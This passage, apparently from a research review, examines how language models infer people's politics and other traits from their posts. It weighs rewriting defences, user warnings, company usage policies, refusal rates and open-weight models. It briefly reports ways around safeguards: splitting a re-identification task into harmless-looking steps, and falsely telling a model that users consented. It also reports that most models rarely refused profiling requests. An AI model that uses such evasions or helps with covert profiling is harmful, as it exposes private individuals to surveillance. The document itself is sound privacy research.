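None of these experiments measured whether rewriting hides a person's politics. Most tested the usual eight attributes, such as age, job and location. Duan and colleagues also tested health conditions, and *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) tested whether differentially private rewriting hides an author's identity or gender. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh write that GRASP would need new training data to protect political views and that how well it would protect them is unknown. Adversarial anonymization with a general-purpose model would be easier to adapt, because the user could add political alignment to the list of traits.

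Results for other traits give a rough idea of how well rewriting might hide someone's politics. In its most private round, GRASP lowered the accuracy of inferring occupation from 58% to 8%, but that of inferring income only from 56% to 54%. A few specific words often reveal a job, whereas income can show in many small remarks about shopping, rent and holidays. Politics is probably closer to income in this respect.

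Accuracy also can't fall far when there are only a few possible answers. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a refined version of the loop that also picks out the most revealing words. It lowered a model's accuracy on location from 74% to 7% and on gender from 79% to 53%. The drop for gender was smaller, but it left the model close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The same limit applies when a model guesses which of two equally common parties someone supports.

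A revealing topic is harder to remove than a revealing word. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 could sometimes guess an author's sex from the subject of a post, such as which shade of lipstick to wear, even after rewriting had removed every mention of it. Lee and colleagues found religious debates on Debate.org almost as revealing as political ones, and rewriting a religious debate to hide its subject would remove the argument itself.

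The nurse's post has the same problem. After two rounds it no longer reveals her job or city, but it still contains her complaint about bike lanes, from which a model might infer that she is conservative. To prevent this, the second model would have to soften or delete the complaint, which was the point of the post. Incidental clues are easier to remove. Someone asking about tyres can replace "my Tesla" with "my car" and lose very little.

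AURA leaves people's opinions in the text because it is meant for interviews that researchers want to analyse. This could suit a pseudonymous user who is happy for strangers to read their views but doesn't want an employer to know who holds them, though it doesn't help someone who posts under their own name.

### A hundred rewritten posts

Rewriting can hide a person's attitudes well in each post and still fail to hide them across the posting history. Suppose a model guesses a person's party correctly from 62% of individual posts, and rewriting lowers that to 54%. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over the model's guesses from 101 rewritten posts is still right about 79% of the time, roughly the same as a vote over 11 original posts. Errors shared across posts would probably lower that figure, but the small clues left in each post can still add up.

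The best evidence on whole collections of rewritten posts is about identifying authors rather than inferring attitudes. In *Keep It Private*, Bao and Carpuat (2024) trained a model to disguise writing style one text at a time. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) tested whether an observer with 16 rewritten blog posts by one person could find the matching set among those of 250 authors. The right author was among the observer's top eight guesses 94% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

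Ma and her colleagues' own method generates several versions of each post and chooses those that make the person's posts, taken as a whole, less like one another and more like other people's. This lowered the observer's success to 61%, which is an improvement but far from anonymity. The method is also designed to preserve the sentiment of each post, and did so for about 84% of Reddit posts, which means many of the person's likes and dislikes should still be visible. Ma and her colleagues acknowledge that topics and preferences can remain.

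A person with a long posting history may not need to rewrite every post to reveal less. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, built a profiler that cites the posts behind each inference. When it inferred age or sex from real Reddit histories, it cited only about 3% of a person's posts. Lee and colleagues similarly found that two or three texts often reveal a person's party.

Posts that the profiler doesn't cite can contain the same clues. For 30 Reddit users whose age or sex the profiler had inferred correctly, the researchers deleted the cited posts and ran it again. It was still right 73% of the time, compared with 88% when they deleted the same number of random posts. Some of these correct answers must be luck, since a random guess about sex is right half the time. Khan and colleagues suggest checking the history again after each set of changes and rewriting whatever the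 profiler cites next. They did not test how many rounds this would take, or whether it would hide a user's politics.

### Stronger models and old originals

A user who checks a rewrite with a weak model will overestimate how well it protects them against a stronger one. Yan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite SynthPAI comments, then tested how well several models could infer personal attributes from the rewritten versions. GPT-3.5 correctly inferred 32% of the attributes and Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred 42%. Rewriting lowered both models' accuracy by about the same number of points, but Gemini had been more accurate on the original comments.

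Some rewrites disguise a clue instead of removing it. In one experiment, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised their model only when the attacker used in training guessed correctly. The model learned to reword clues just enough to mislead that attacker, but GLM-5 could still interpret many of them. On a set of harder texts, GLM-5 inferred 43% of the attributes, compared with 38% when the training penalised every confident guess, right or wrong.

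Yan and colleagues also tried keeping the post's wording and adding a string of characters that makes a model refuse to profile the author. This lowered accuracy to below 7% on several open models. But finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and an observer who notices the string can delete it.

Rewriting a public post also has to protect against models that don't exist yet. Li and colleagues say that success against their three observers doesn't establish protection against future ones. Only differential privacy can guarantee such protection, but the guarantee is too weak to be reassuring at privacy budgets that leave the text readable.

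A more immediate problem is that rewriting a post, like deleting it, doesn't change copies that have already been saved, and an observer may be able to match the new version to the old one. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* describes attacks that do this by comparing a rewritten text with a list of possible originals and choosing the closest in wording or meaning. If someone rewrites only their new posts, an observer can ignore those and read the old ones under the same username.

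Opening a new account helps only if nobody can link it to the old one. Ma and colleagues came closest to testing this. An observer who could read original news articles by 500 journalists had to work out which of them had written a set of rewritten tweets. With the best version of the rewriting method, the right journalist was among the observer's top eight guesses less than 6% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. Tweets and news articles differ a lot in style, though, so linking them was probably harder than linking two accounts on the same site. None of these studies appears to have tested whether an observer with a person's old Reddit comments could find the matching account among rewritten ones.

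## Warnings to users and restrictions by AI companies

People will rewrite a post only if they realise what it reveals. Researchers have therefore tried showing people what a model can infer about them, hoping they will post more carefully. The companies that supply the models could also forbid profiling, train models to refuse it and ban customers who do it anyway. Warnings seem to change what people intend to do, but there is little evidence that warnings or company rules have prevented much profiling.

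### A simulated social network

Yu, Símon and Wilson presented *The Neighborhood* in 2026 at ICWSM, a conference on social media research. The paper describes an experiment in which 262 people were told that they were trying out a new social network. Each person created a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking posts and following others. All the other users were fictional, and a language model wrote their posts and replies.

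The researchers then explained that a model could profile participants from this activity and asked for their permission. Forty-four people, about one in six, refused. The other 218 received a report with GPT-4o's guesses about their age, gender, region of the United States and other traits such as personality, along with explanations for the guesses.

GPT-4o guessed gender correctly 78% of the time and age 43% of the time, judging by the details participants had given the recruitment site. The researchers didn't ask it for political views. Its input also included each person's display name, biography and location, so some guesses needed little inference. Some participants had entered their region in their profile, while others had entered false details.

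Yu and colleagues call these scores a marked improvement on an earlier trial with Reddit posts, and attribute the improvement to the extra information from likes and follows. But GPT-4o scored 76% and 41% in that trial, which used only 100 posts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who were more active on the site rated the guesses as more accurate, but the correlation was tiny (0.093).

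After the report, 56.7% of participants said they expected to think more carefully about what their online actions might reveal. They gave mixed answers about how much such profiling worried them. The researchers didn't ask about this worry beforehand, so they can't tell whether the report made anyone more concerned.

Nobody checked whether participants later posted differently. The study also had no comparison group that used the site without being offered a report. People who have just learned that a study is about privacy may say what they think the researchers want to hear. A better test would show the report to a random half of the participants and compare what the two halves posted over the following months.

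*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) used real data instead of a simulation. Its 465 participants installed an app that could read whichever of their photos, contacts, calendar entries and location they agreed to share, and then saw what a model had inferred about them. Their stated willingness to share such data changed significantly, but this too measures intentions.

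In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and Park, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. They were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or didn't fit how they expected their data to be used. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a good warning would cover a model's wrong inferences as well as its correct ones.

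### What people think a text reveals

A general warning helps only if people can recognise a revealing post. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 American adults could do this, using short comments from SynthPAI, the collection of invented Reddit-style comments. Each comment revealed one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or location, and participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight.

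Participants were right 48% of the time about which attribute a comment revealed, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

For some combinations of comment and attribute, more than half of the participants also wrongly thought a model could infer the attribute from the comment. Someone told only to be careful may therefore hide harmless details and leave the revealing ones.

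Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped a model from inferring the attribute. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that replaces or generalises personal details, succeeded at most 24% of the time, counting only the comments in which it found something to change.

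One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the "ornate halls" of Munich's Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, from which a model could still infer Munich. One participant hid the location better by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, and leaving out the ornate halls.

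The researchers also sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Some rewrites used more than one:

| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Being vague | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The success rates overstate how often rewrites work, because the researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of successful and failed ones. The rate for vagueness is also based on only 14 rewrites. Still, it makes sense that paraphrasing did worst, since it changes the words but usually leaves the revealing fact.

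Hiding political views is probably harder. These participants knew which attribute to hide and had to hide it in only one short comment. Someone with ten years of posts has neither advantage and may not care enough to try. Even after learning what the comments revealed, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four attributes in the survey.

Warnings rely entirely on the people at risk to protect themselves, and they can also do harm. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that frightened users may leave social media and lose contact with others, and that a demonstration of profiling could inspire someone to try it.

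### What the companies forbid

The companies that run the models can act without the user's help. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter. This is how far each company bans the uses that matter most here:

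| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a stranger's politics from posts | Yes, as profiling | Not explicitly, except for AI agents | Not explicitly |
| Choosing which voters get which message | Yes | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
| Monitoring people online without consent | Yes, for private or sensitive information | Yes, including analysis of data collected earlier | Yes |
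| Finding the person behind a pseudonym | Not explicitly | Yes, if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm | Not explicitly |
| Police and intelligence work | Yes, without OpenAI's approval | Yes for surveillance, but government contracts can differ | No separate rule |

OpenAI has the clearest ban on political inference. It forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". It doesn't define "sensitive", but the ban on profiling should cover political opinions.

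Read literally, the ban would also cover an academic who used OpenAI's models to repeat Lee and colleagues' Reddit experiment. OpenAI has no general exemption for research, though it can grant exceptions to specific partners.

For campaigns, the main distinction is between studying voters as a group and making decisions about individuals. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to summarise polls and analyse data for trends, but bans them from using the company's models to decide which voter should receive which message. A campaign could therefore ask ChatGPT what 10,000 survey answers show about rents, but not which respondents should get a leaflet about rent control.

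Anthropic's ban on tracking people is broad enough to cover giving a model someone's old posts, but it may not cover a user who pastes in a neighbour's comments and asks once how the neighbour votes. The policy mentions political opinions only in connection with inferring them from biometric data, so, like the EU's AI Act, it does not explicitly address inferring them from text.

Anthropic is stricter about AI agents. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bans using agents to profile people based on "sensitive characteristics" or "personal circumstances". A system like AutoProfiler would probably break this rule if it ran on Anthropic's models.

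Anthropic's usage policy might not stop a company from selling political labels. It bans compiling profiles for sale without people's agreement, but only if the profiles further another prohibited use. Anthropic had earlier announced in *Usage policy update* that it was prohibiting uses that involve "voter and campaign targeting", but the current policy contains no such clause.

Google bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without legally required consent. It can make exceptions, including for scientific work or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

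### How often models refuse

A company can forbid profiling while its models still do it on request. Du and colleagues measured how often six models flagged AutoProfiler's requests as unsafe. Google's Gemini 1.5 flagged 8.4% of them, Anthropic's Claude 3 flagged 2.3%, and GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 flagged none. A model could still answer a request it had flagged, so the refusal rates may have been lower.

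Du and colleagues told all five companies about the problem in December 2024, eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-4o and o3 never refused in Alizadeh and colleagues' tests either. These models are now old, but nobody appears to have published comparable figures for newer ones.

There is some evidence that models sometimes refuse to re-identify people. When Lermen and colleagues had an agent try to identify 33 of the scientists Anthropic had interviewed, the agent gave no name for 22 of them. They count refusals and failures together, so the refusal rate is unknown. Tianshi Li, who had attempted the same task earlier, got around the safeguards by splitting it into steps that each looked harmless.

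Profiling is hard for a model to detect because users often do not state their purpose. A stalker could word a request in the same way as a forum moderator who wants a summary of a member's comments before deciding on an appeal, a journalist researching what a candidate used to say about immigration, or a user checking what their own posting history reveals.

Asking the customer whether the people being profiled have consented doesn't solve this, because a model can't check the answer. The University of Zurich researchers told their profiling model that the Reddit users had consented, which was false.

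Stricter filters would also block a lot of legitimate work. If one in 1,000 requests to summarise someone's posts were meant for covert profiling, a filter that blocked 90% of those and 2% of the rest would block about 22 harmless requests for every profiling request it blocked.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can detect re-identification, because their own method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which look like ordinary use. But a company can look for patterns across an account, while a model may see only a single conversation. Someone who submits the histories of 5,000 strangers is easier to notice than someone who submits one, although the larger batch might come from a business sorting complaints. Account-level checks are therefore more promising against mass profiling than against a person who is curious about a colleague.

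### Banned accounts

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes using automated systems and human review to find misuse. Anthropic also monitors use, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total covers violations of several policies, including rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so it doesn't show how many customers were profiling people.

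In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The tool searched X, Facebook and other platforms for posts about protests, and its operators claimed that it sent reports to Chinese security services. In an October 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned more accounts that had asked for help with plans for similar systems.

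These cases are good evidence that a company can notice and remove such customers, but weaker evidence that bans stop surveillance. OpenAI's models had helped with the code and sales pitch for the tool in the February report, but the tool seems to have analysed posts with other models, including Meta's Llama. Losing access to ChatGPT would therefore have inconvenienced the operators but would not have stopped the tool from working.

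### Governments as customers

Companies have a harder time enforcing their rules against a government than against an anonymous account. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The designation can make it harder for federal agencies to buy from the company.

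Anthropic was evidently prepared to lose business over these limits, but it is less clear whether its refusal protected anyone from surveillance. ConductAtlas doesn't describe a particular surveillance project, and a government that can't buy one company's model can buy another's.

Anthropic's current policy allows contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public policy what a given agency may do. OpenAI reviews national security and law enforcement uses before approving them, and says even approved customers must follow its rules on mass domestic surveillance.

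What a restriction on mass domestic surveillance covers depends on what "mass" and "domestic" mean. Searching everyone's posts for criticism of ICE would presumably count as mass surveillance, but following a few thousand people picked out by a keyword search might not. Reading the posts of someone who applies for a visa from abroad may or may not count as domestic surveillance.

Both companies have rules about decisions as well as monitoring. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes migration decisions without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation on someone's immigration status, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. That is more notice than ICE gives the people it monitors, although a government contract could change these terms. Agencies rarely disclose which models their contractors use, so an immigrant is unlikely to find out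 whether either company's rules apply.

### Models that anyone can run

AI companies can't enforce any of these restrictions against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download, and then can't see the requests, close an account or withdraw the copy. A licence can prohibit profiling, but the developer would have to learn about a violation some other way. Users can also retrain a model to remove its tendency to refuse.

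Open-weight models are good enough for much of this profiling. Du and colleagues ran Llama 3 on four specialised graphics processors and had it profile the same academics as GPT-4. Of the attributes it inferred, 83% were correct for privacy researchers and 84% for doctoral students, five or six percentage points below GPT-4. Lee and colleagues found that a small Llama model that can run on a home computer also came fairly close to GPT-4o when tested on Reddit users.

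A government contractor or data broker can avoid company restrictions by buying hardware and running its own model. The restrictions therefore work best against people who lack the skill or equipment to do this, such as a jealous ex-partner with a chatbot subscription. But measured refusal rates suggest that the models of 2024 and 2025 rarely stopped even these people.

Radway and colleagues recommend tightening the acceptable-use policies of the models that such profiling systems are likely to use. They also want phones to keep warning people about what an app could infer from the data they share. These warnings would work whichever model the app used. Stricter policies would have been hard to enforce even against the researchers' own app, because it used a copy of Llama 3.3 running on a university's computers.
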